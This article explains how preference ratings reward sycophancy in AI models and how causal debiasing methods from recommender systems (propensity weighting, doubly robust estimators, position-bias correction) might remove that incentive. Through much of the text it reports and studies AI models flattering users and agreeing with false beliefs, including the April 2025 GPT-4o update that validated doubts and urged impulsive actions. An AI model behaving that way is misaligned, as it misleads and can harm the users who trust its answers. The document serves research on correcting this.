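# Causal debiasing methods for removing sycophancy incentives from preference data

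## What is the problem, and what makes it a causal one?

Companies train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's ratings of their answers. People sometimes rate an answer higher because it agrees with them or flatters them, and training on such ratings can teach an assistant to put agreement and flattery ahead of accuracy or sound judgement, which researchers call sycophancy. Causal debiasing methods are statistical techniques for removing this incentive from the ratings. Many come from work on recommender systems, which choose the films or products to show a customer. In that field, clicks and star ratings have long been a skewed record of what people want.

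A user with a cold tells an AI assistant that antibiotics will clear it up faster, and asks how to space out some pills left over from last year. The assistant could draw up a schedule, or it could explain that the pills won't help because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. This user gets the schedule, is pleased, and clicks thumbs up. Another user with the same cold and the same belief gets the explanation, feels a little foolish, and closes the window without rating it. The company's log now has a positive rating for the wrong answer and no rating for the right one.

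Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) deliberately set up a similar choice in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write answers that either corrected the user and explained why, or agreed as persuasively as possible. Crowd-workers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so the experiment measured how often a persuasive argument misleads a bystander, not how much users enjoy being told they're right.

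### From a thumbs up to a trained model

Preference data record which answers people liked, through choices between two answers, thumbs up or down, or behaviour such as copying an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They use preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The language model then generates many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

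For choices between two answers, the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(y) for the score of answer y to some prompt. The model is

P(y preferred to y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y'))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Training runs the formula backwards. It looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all recorded pairs. If people who see the two antibiotics answers side by side pick the agreeing one 73 times in 100, the best-fitting reward model scores it about 1 higher. Whether antibiotics work on colds appears nowhere in the calculation.

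Lambert calls the reward learned from preference data "at best a proxy objective" and lists sycophancy among the biases data collectors should watch for. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update over sycophantic behaviour. Preference data are no longer the only training signal, since a checker can score answers directly in much of mathematics and programming. But they still shape how assistants talk to people about everything else, and according to Lambert, the leading laboratories guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

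### Success, approval, agreement and recording

Four quantities need separate names.

- **S**, task success: whether the answer was correct or did what the user needed, judged independently of whether the user liked it.
- **A**, approval: whether the user liked the answer, recorded or not.
- **G**, agreement: whether the answer endorses the view the user stated or implied.
- **O**, recording: whether the user left any feedback for the system to store.

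The schedule for the leftover pills has S = 0, G = 1, A = 1 and O = 1. The explanation about viruses has S = 1 and G = 0, and A = 0 because the second user was displeased. That user gave no rating, so O = 0 and the company never learns A.

In a causal graph, an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. Here an arrow runs from S to A because people like answers that work, and another runs from G to A because people like to hear that they are right. A third runs from A to O because a delighted or furious user is more likely to click than an indifferent one. The company wants S, but preference data record A, and only where O = 1.

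Some evidence supports both arrows into A. Sharma and colleagues had a language model rate 15,000 pairs of answers from one public dataset on 23 features, then tested which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A regression on existing data is also weaker evidence of influence than an experiment.

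Users are often right, and a good answer then agrees with them, so G itself is not the fault. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measure agreement regardless of truth, but count it as sycophancy only when the user's stance is false. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use the term "inappropriate agreement" and also count strongly challenging a valid claim as an error. Penalizing all agreement would produce an assistant that disputes users' correct claims.

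Bhattacharjee and colleagues computed how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable in three public preference datasets. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's crowd-workers played the user; 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote; and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. In HH-RLHF the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones, which is roughly the pattern one would hope for. In Chatbot Arena the margin was larger for the invalid moral claims, at 23.4 points, than for the valid factual ones, at 14.2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even the benign pattern is risky, because a reward model trained on a dataset full of valid claims,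 where agreement is rewarded for good reasons, may still learn to reward agreement in general.

Why not just look at the data and separate the two influences? On a plain question of fact, S and G are locked together inside any one conversation. If the user's belief is false, an answer that endorses it is wrong. If the belief is true, an answer that rejects it is wrong. No rewording of the pill schedule will make it both agreeing and correct. To find out how much of a thumbs up came from agreement and how much from correctness, an analyst has to compare conversations where the user was right with conversations where the user was wrong, and those are different questions, often from different people. (Flattery is easier to isolate, because one can add a compliment to a correct answer and leave the rest alone.)

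### What would have happened otherwise

The user with the cold takes the pills and feels fine a week later. Whether the pills helped depends on how the same person would have felt that week without them, and with a cold, they would have felt fine anyway. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) defines causal effects this way. Each person has one potential outcome under treatment and another without it, and the treatment has an effect on that person if the two differ. Only one of these outcomes can ever be observed, so analysts usually estimate the average effect over a population instead.

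An answer is a treatment in this sense, and approval is an outcome. The first user has a potential approval for the schedule, which the log contains, and a potential approval for the explanation, which nobody will see. A reward model has to predict unobserved approvals like the second one, because it is used to score answers that no one has rated.

Simply comparing people who got one answer with people who got another can mislead, as an example from Hernán and Robins shows. Children who take antibiotics are less likely to be at the park the next day because they are ill, not because the medicine keeps them from playing. Illness is a confounder, something that influences both the treatment (taking antibiotics) and the outcome (being at the park). In chat data, a confounder influences both which answers a person sees and how that person rates them.

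Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that common ways of collecting preference data can cause this problem because the people who rate the answers often wrote the prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, so they receive answers full of jargon, which they also like. A reward model trained on the pooled data may then learn to reward jargon for all users. The same could happen with sycophancy. If novices hold more false beliefs than experts and also give higher ratings in general, agreeing with false beliefs will appear to raise ratings more in the pooled data than it does for any particular rater.

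Randomization removes confounding by making the choice of treatment independent of everything else that affects the outcome. If a café owner puts a sign on the pavement only on sunny days, the difference in takings between days with and without the sign will mostly reflect the weather. If the owner tosses a coin each morning to decide, both groups will include sunny days, and the difference in takings will be due to the sign, apart from chance variation. An assistant could likewise toss a coin to choose between the schedule and the explanation, and the difference in thumbs ratings would show the effect of the answer on approval, provided that everyone rated.

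The last term, "unbiased", describes an estimator (a recipe for computing a quantity from data) whose errors cancel on average over many repetitions. A bathroom scale that reads a little high some mornings and a little low on others, but is right on average, is unbiased for weight. That doesn't make it unbiased for body fat, and tuning it won't either. Every estimator has a target of estimation, the quantity it would recover exactly if its assumptions held and the data were unlimited, and "unbiased" applies only to that target.

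This matters a great deal for chat ratings. In an invented example, a thousand users with the antibiotics belief get an answer that agrees with them, and another thousand get one that corrects them. Users rate an answer 10 percent of the time if they like it and 5 percent of the time if they dislike it.

| | Agreeing answer | Correcting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it, out of 1,000 | 700 | 500 |
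| Recorded thumbs up | 70 | 50 |
| Recorded thumbs down | 15 | 25 |
| Approval among recorded ratings | 82% | 67% |
| Approval among all users | 70% | 50% |
| Task success | 0% | 100% |

The recorded ratings overstate approval of both answers. Propensity weighting, which weights each rating by the inverse of its chance of being recorded, would recover the true approval of 70 and 50 percent if the analyst knew those chances. It would be unbiased for A, but it would also widen the wrong answer's lead from about 16 points to 20.

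Causal analysis of pairwise choices has the same limit, because even when its assumptions hold, it only estimates what people would prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state three assumptions under which logged choices can be used to infer what people would choose in general. First, the recorded choice must be the one the person would make for that prompt and pair of answers. Second, no unobserved factor may influence both which texts people see and how they judge them. Third, every combination of prompt and answers must have some chance of appearing, a condition known as positivity or overlap. No dataset comes close to meeting the third assumption for whole texts, so they relax it to combinations of underlying features such as topic, tone and correctness. They warn that the effects of features that always occur together cannot be separated.

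### Missing ratings, wrong comparisons, wrong measure

Epidemiologists classify biases by source because different sources need different corrections. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) uses the common division into selection, confounding and measurement bias.

Selection bias arises when the people or records in the analysis do not represent the population of interest. In chat data, whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been, which is the arrow from A to O. Analysts can correct for this by reweighting the observed ratings or modeling the missing ones.

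Confounding bias comes from uncontrolled common causes of treatment and outcome, as with the medical experts and their jargon. The ratings may be complete and sincere, but the analyst has compared people who differ in those causes. Randomizing which answers people see removes the bias, and so does comparing similar people, if the log records the common causes.

Measurement bias is a discrepancy between the recorded value and the true value of what one set out to measure. Even if every user rated every answer and a coin decided who saw what, which would remove both selection and confounding, a thumbs up would still record A where the company wanted S. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) describes the general case as a gap between the observed outcome and the true potential outcome under the same treatment. Sycophancy is an awkward case because the error is differential, meaning that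 its rate depends on a feature of the answer. Stray clicks that affected all answers equally would shrink the measured difference between good and bad ones, but errors that depend on G can reverse it, as they do in the table above.

Correcting one bias and leaving the others can do little good or even make the estimate worse. Wijesuriya and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets modelled on a study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma, with all three biases present. With no correction, the estimated effect (on a logarithmic scale) was off by about 51 percent. Correcting a single bias left it off by at least 47 percent, and correcting only the misreported asthma diagnoses left it off by more than 500 percent. Correcting all three together reduced the error to about 5 percent.

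That last figure depends on using the right error rates in the correction. In a simulation, the researchers set those rates themselves. In real data, as Wijesuriya and colleagues stress, nobody can estimate them from the observed records alone. They have to come from earlier studies, expert opinion, or a validation sample in which someone measured the true value. For the antibiotics chat, that means a person or a reliable checker has to judge some of the answers right or wrong, without considering whether the user was pleased.

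## How do ratings that favour agreement make a model more sycophantic?

Ratings affect an assistant only through training. For them to make it more sycophantic, people have to rate agreeing answers higher, the reward model has to learn that pattern, and the assistant has to already give some agreeing answers for training to reinforce. People's preference for agreeing answers now looks weaker and less consistent than it did in 2023.

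### How much do raters reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues used a very simple regression to link choices to agreement. It adds up a weight for each feature on which two answers differ and turns the sum into a probability. It still predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. On 95 percent of the misconceptions in the test, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. The agreeing answers were also more polished, which partly explains the 95 percent figure. People wrote the corrections that had no explanation, while each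 agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts as judged by a similar reward model.

Many requests to assistants have no answer that can be checked. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more hedged, indirect language than the rejected ones. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, or to suggest coping with a situation rather than changing it. Yet the eight assistants in the study accepted the user's framing in 90 percent of answers, compared with 60 percent for human advisers. There is no clear sign that these preference data reward accepting the user's framing.

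In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few describable features, and then checked which features predicted the choice. They did not choose the features in advance. In Community Alignment, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism won 12 percentage points more often, with length held constant. Answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms won less often in that dataset but more often on Reddit. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, so these results don't concern false factual beliefs. They also warn that their features may not cause the choices. This hardly matters for training, because a reward model can learn any feature that predicts a choice, causal or not.

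Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the small margins they measured weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The effect of stakes also differed between datasets. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. They suspect that raters' instructions explain the differences between datasets, since a visitor to Chatbot Arena may simply vote for the answer they like, while Community Alignment asks its annotators to think about values. If so, an analyst could not measure a single "rater bias" once and subtract it from every dataset.

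*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how people react when an assistant takes their side in a personal conflict, which none of these datasets shows. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and analysis plans fixed in advance. A single interaction with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the conflict, yet they trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. These results are closer to the case of the user who wants to take leftover antibiotics than votes from people the answer doesn't affect.

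### From reward to behavior

Suppose the reward model does score agreement higher. Shapira and colleagues work out what training then does, starting with a single prompt that contains a false belief. Before this stage, the model (called the base model) gives each possible answer y with some probability π_base(y). Training looks for new probabilities that earn a high average reward, minus a charge for moving away from the base model. The best solution has a known form:

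π_β(y) = π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward and β is the optimization strength. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets training move the model further from the base model. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In effect, training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

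With G again standing for agreement (1 or 0), the new probability of agreement is the base model's average of G · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old probability, which is the average of G, leaves

change in agreement = Cov(G, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, here across the base model's answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger exponentiated rewards. The equation holds at any strength.

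For example, a base model might agree with the false belief 30 percent of the time, and a reward model might score every agreeing answer 1 and every correcting answer 0. At strength 1, each agreeing answer gets a weight of e, about 2.72, and each correcting answer gets a weight of 1. The ratio of agreeing to correcting answers rises from 30:70 to about 82:70, so the model agrees 54 percent of the time. The covariance formula gives the same rise of 24 points, because 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 is 0.36, and dividing by a Z of 1.52 gives 0.24. At strength 2, each agreeing answer gets a weight of e², about 7.39, and the model agrees 76 percent of the time.

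A lead of one unit is large, since it means raters pick the agreeing answer 73 percent of the time. If they pick it only 55 percent of the time, the lead is 0.2, and strength 1 raises agreement from 30 to just 34 percent. But in this example only the product of lead and strength matters, so strength 5 brings agreement back to 54 percent. The small margins in the preference datasets can therefore still have a large effect.

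The effect also depends on how often the base model already agrees with the false belief. Training amplifies existing agreement, so a model that agrees only 1 percent of the time still agrees less than 3 percent of the time after training at strength 1 with the full one-unit lead.

When training is weak, the formula becomes simpler. For small β, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is approximately

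β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers)

where p is the base model's rate of agreement. The difference in brackets is the mean reward gap. In the example, strength 0.1 gives 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1, or 2.1 points, which is almost exactly right. Weak training increases agreement if the gap is positive and reduces it if the gap is negative.

### Why a majority is not enough

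Shapira and colleagues connect the reward gap to raters through mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they convert the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The average over all mixed pairs is their mixed-pair statistic. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two answers' scores, so with unlimited data the mixed-pair statistic equals the mean reward gap.

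The mean reward gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because log-odds give a lopsided loss much more weight than a narrow win. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild, and raters prefer each of them to a correction 60 percent of the time. The tenth tells the user to double the dose, and raters prefer it to a correction 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of comparisons overall. In log-odds, a 60 percent win rate is +0.41 and a 1 percent win rate is −4.60, so the mean reward gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Very weak training would therefore make the model agree slightly less.

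The mean gap is a guide only to the effect of small training steps. At strength 1, training nearly eliminates the reckless answers but multiplies the weight of the mild ones by 1.5. If the base model agreed 30 percent of the time, it now agrees about 37 percent of the time, so it is safer in one respect but more sycophantic overall. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, in which weak training increases sycophancy but strong training reduces it because a few of the corrections are outstanding.

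Raters may tilt towards agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. They may also hold the same mistaken belief themselves, which is why Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt is larger when people rate answers to their own prompts.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues added misleading user remarks to factual questions. One prompt asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that the user thinks the answer is yes but isn't sure. In others, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

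The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrective ones on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. This rate was similar for models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant.

To test whether this tilt predicts behavior, they used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This approximates training with less compute, and a larger N corresponds to a larger β. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

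The design partly guarantees the best-of-N result, because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and to pick the answers. The result does show that a tilt measured on answers that one model was instructed to write carries over to another model's ordinary answers. The experiment doesn't test the link between raters' choices and the reward, because nobody collected new human choices. The agreeing and correcting answers also came from different instructions, so they may differ in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone.

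The theory makes the idealized assumptions that the reward model is fitted to unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum. The exact match between raters' log-odds and the reward gap also depends on human choices fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Real choices can be inconsistent, since people may prefer a to b and b to c, but c to a. In that case, a tilt among raters toward agreement guarantees a positive reward gap only if the tilt is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32 while the fitted rewards favor correction by 0.07.

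### How much does this stage add?

A model can also be sycophantic before anyone trains it on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly developed models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, sides with the user on matters of opinion, and shows the social sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues describe. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training.

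Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four others, and made no difference in one. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3's rate of siding with the user on opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent during a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That round used no human ratings.

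These results fit the theory better than the title suggests. Shapira and colleagues predict that sycophancy will rise or fall from the base model's level, depending on the tilt. If the tilt favors correction on most prompts, we would expect a mixture of rises and falls. Sharma and colleagues also saw a mixture. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, while best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced others. They noted that sycophancy was present from the start, but that a reward model that strongly penalized it should have trained it out, which did not happen.

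Even if most sycophancy comes from earlier training stages, the reward could still be used to remove it. Neutral ratings would leave the inherited level unchanged. Similarly, the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive aims only to stop training from adding to the base model's sycophancy.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an automated judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with those values played down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore shows that a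 judge's values can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often they do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a product used by the public is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that these ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

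In theory, a small change in how reward signals are weighted might be enough to make a model more sycophantic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.5 lower than a correction, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight and the thumbs signal 20 percent, agreement scores 0.2 lower overall, and weak training reduces it. If the weights shift to 60 and 40 percent and the signals themselves stay the same, agreement scores 0.1 higher, and the same training increases it.

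Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compares a random group of users given the new version with users of the old one. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update.

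OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. It made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began rolling the model back fully to the previous version, which took about a day.

Because assignment was random, the A/B test probably gave a fair estimate of how much users approved of the new model. But it measured only approval and use, so if agreement was raising approval, sycophancy would have looked like an improvement. A larger test would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this problem.

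It is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither of its posts reports an experiment that removes only that signal. OpenAI also said the signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

Other public votes also carry unwanted incentives. In the Chatbot Arena data, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the competing answer was toxic. A reward model trained on the unaltered votes picked the safe answer only 8.9 percent of the time on a safety test where guessing would get 25 percent. After the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly, the figure rose to 46.2 percent, with no loss on the other skills they tested. The repair depended on the researchers'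 own judgment that those votes were wrong, which did not come from the voting data.

As part of its response, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. On the training signal, OpenAI's earlier and shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That might help with users who come to regret an answer, but a user whose cold clears up after a week of useless antibiotics will probably still be satisfied with the answer.

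## What do propensity methods correct in recommender systems?

Users of a recommender system don't choose at random what to rate. When Yahoo's internet radio service LaunchCast surveyed its listeners in 2006, about 65 percent said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, according to *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012). About 94 percent said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78 percent for songs they hated and 37 percent for songs they felt neutral about.

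Each listener then rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for these songs than for the ones the same listeners had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, the listener had already rated the random song, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so the listeners' standards had not changed. The difference came from which songs got rated. Listeners chose what to rate, and their earlier ratings had already steered LaunchCast towards songs they liked.

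Statisticians call such ratings missing not at random, meaning that whether a rating is absent depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for known features.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose 100 people watch a film. Fifty are fans of the genre and would give it five stars. The other fifty would give it one star, so the true mean is 3. Fans rate films 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, so the expected ratings are 40 fives and 10 ones, with a mean of 4.2.

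If the site knows who is a fan, it can correct the bias in the average. Each recorded rating of 5 represents 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and each recorded rating of 1 represents 1/0.2 = 5 people. The weighted total is 40 × 1.25 × 5 + 10 × 5 × 1 = 300, and dividing by 100 people gives an average of 3.

This is propensity weighting, also called inverse propensity scoring, or IPS. Write A_i for the rating person i would give, O_i for whether the site records it (1 or 0), and p_i for the propensity, the probability that O_i is 1. For N people,

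IPS estimate = (1/N) Σ O_i A_i / p_i

The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines. The ratings A_i are fixed and only the recording is random, so the average of the estimate over many repetitions is

(1/N) Σ E[O_i] A_i / p_i

= (1/N) Σ p_i A_i / p_i = (1/N) Σ A_i

The first step uses the additivity of averages, and the second uses the fact that O_i equals 1 with probability p_i. The propensities then cancel, leaving the true mean. The proof doesn't depend on what A_i measures, so the estimate would still be unbiased if A_i were replaced by another number, such as the error of a prediction.

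*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) used IPS in that second way. A recommender predicts ratings that users haven't given, but developers usually judge it by its average error on the ratings users have given. To test how misleading that average can be, the researchers took 100,000 real film ratings, used a model to fill in the rest of the table for 944 users and 1,683 films, and then hid about 95 percent of it. Four- and five-star ratings had the best chance of staying visible, and each star below four divided that chance by four.

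"Recommendations as Treatments" compares several artificial predictors using only the visible ratings. One was perfect except that it predicted five stars for some films the user would have given one. Another made the same number of mistakes, but on films the user would have given four. The first had a true average error of 0.102 stars, and the second 0.026. On the visible ratings alone, the first appeared better, with an error of 0.011 against 0.173, because one-star ratings were rarely visible. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gave average estimates of 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

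In that test the researchers set the propensities themselves. They also trained recommenders on two real datasets with estimated propensities, weighting each rating's training error by one over its propensity. They then tested the recommenders on ratings of randomly assigned items. On the Yahoo songs, the mean squared error fell from 1.89 without weighting to 0.99 with it. The second dataset came from 290 crowd-workers who each shopped for a coat in a mock online store, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. On this dataset, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

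The propensities for the two datasets came from different places. For the coats, Schnabel and colleagues predicted which ones a worker would rate from features such as the worker's age and the coat's color. For the songs, they let the propensity depend on the rating itself and used Bayes' rule:

P(recorded | rating r) = P(r | recorded) · P(recorded) / P(r)

In the film example, fives make up 80 percent of recorded ratings, half of all viewers leave a rating, and half of all viewers would give a five. The formula returns 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 80 percent, which is the true rate at which fans leave ratings. But the site's records don't show the share of all viewers who would give a five. For the songs, the researchers took the corresponding shares from 5 percent of the randomly assigned ratings. The weighted recommender therefore used some random data that the unweighted one lacked, and the larger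 of the two improvements depended on that data.

### Small propensities

An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one. Suppose the people who dislike the film rate it only 1 percent of the time, so each of their ratings gets a weight of 100, while the fans still leave 40 recorded fives. In about 61 percent of samples, nobody who dislikes the film rates it, and IPS gives 2.5. One rating from that group raises the estimate to 3.5, and two raise it to 4.5. The estimates average 3 across samples, as expected from the proof, but no single sample gives 3.

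In the example, a one-star rating also absurdly pushes the estimate up, because IPS always divides by 100 people, whatever the weights add up to. Self-normalized IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead. Its estimate is 5 with no one-star ratings and 2.3 with one, so it moves in the right direction, though a single person still changes it a lot. Schnabel and colleagues found the bias of self-normalized IPS negligible in their film experiment, and it often varied less than plain IPS.

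A blunter remedy is clipping, which replaces every propensity below some threshold with the threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent, no weight exceeds 10. The estimate in the example is then 2.5 or 2.6 in most samples, and 2.55 on average. Clipping introduces a bias of 0.45 stars, but it cuts the random variation due to the rare raters from about 0.7 stars to 0.07, and the total error is usually smaller. Clipping remains widely used, according to *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026). Its drawback is that it underrepresents people who seldom give ratings, because it reduces the weight of the ratings they do give.

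### Adding a guess for the missing ratings

Another approach is to predict the missing ratings and fill them in. This involves no large weights, but it fails if the predictions are wrong, and a model that learns from fans may predict other people's ratings badly. The doubly robust estimator combines the two. *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) applied it to predicting ratings. If m_i is the guess for person i and q_i is the estimated propensity, then

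doubly robust estimate = (1/N) Σ [ m_i + O_i (A_i − m_i) / q_i ]

It starts from the guess for everyone. Where a rating exists, it adds the guess's error, weighted to stand for similar errors that nobody recorded. (The recommender literature usually applies the formula to prediction errors rather than to ratings, with the same algebra.) Averaging over the recording, with p_i again the true propensity, gives a bias of

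(1/N) Σ (p_i − q_i)(A_i − m_i) / q_i

Each term multiplies the error in the propensity by the error in the guess. If either is zero for every person, the whole sum is zero. In the original film example, with fans rating 80 percent of the time and others 20 percent, the estimates come out like this on average:

| | Right propensities (80% and 20%) | Wrong propensities (50% for all) |
|---|---|---|
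| Right guesses (5 and 1 stars) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Wrong guesses (4 stars for all) | 3.0 | 4.2 |

When both parts are wrong, the estimator doesn't protect against bias, and in this example it returns the mean of the recorded ratings. In practice, both are usually somewhat wrong. *CDR* (2023) found that when existing doubly robust methods ran on real data, often more than 35 percent of their guesses were harmful.

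In *StableDR*, Li, Zheng and Wu (2022) show that very small estimated propensities can make the doubly robust estimator's errors arbitrarily large. Their variant normalizes the weights so that each lies between 0 and 1, and trains the propensity model under a constraint that preserves the estimator's protection against an error in one of its two models. It usually did best in their comparisons, but the differences were modest and more elaborate methods did not always beat simpler ones. With a standard recommender on the Yahoo songs, the squared error was 0.250 without correction, 0.219 with IPS, 0.209 with the doubly robust estimator and 0.193 with plain self-normalized IPS. These figures are on a different scale from those of Schnabel and colleagues. With a neural recommender on the coats, the doubly robust estimator did slightly worse than no correction.

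### Clicks and position

Search engines have a related problem, because people click results near the top partly because those are the ones they see. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model in which a user clicks a result if they examine it and find it relevant. The chance of examining it depends only on its position:

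P(click at position k) = P(examined at k) × P(relevant)

A missing click is ambiguous because the user may have rejected the result or never looked at it. A click implies that the user examined the result and found it relevant, so the method weights each click by one over the examination rate at its position and needs no weights for unclicked results.

The engine can find the examination rates by swapping results at random. Say users click a certain result 30 percent of the time in first place and 6 percent of the time in fifth. The result is equally relevant in both places, so users must examine fifth place one-fifth as often as first, and a click there should count five times as much. Relative rates are enough because multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change which ranking scores best.

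Joachims and colleagues tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped its top result with the result at a random position among the first 21. They estimated that the lowest examination rate was about 12 percent of the rate at the top. They then trained two rankings on 21 days of ordinary clicks, one with weights and one without. To compare two rankings, they mixed the results of both into a single list and checked which ranking's results drew more clicks. The weighted ranking beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking 87 times, lost 48 times and tied 83 times. Against the unweighted ranking, it won 95 times, lost 60 and tied 102.

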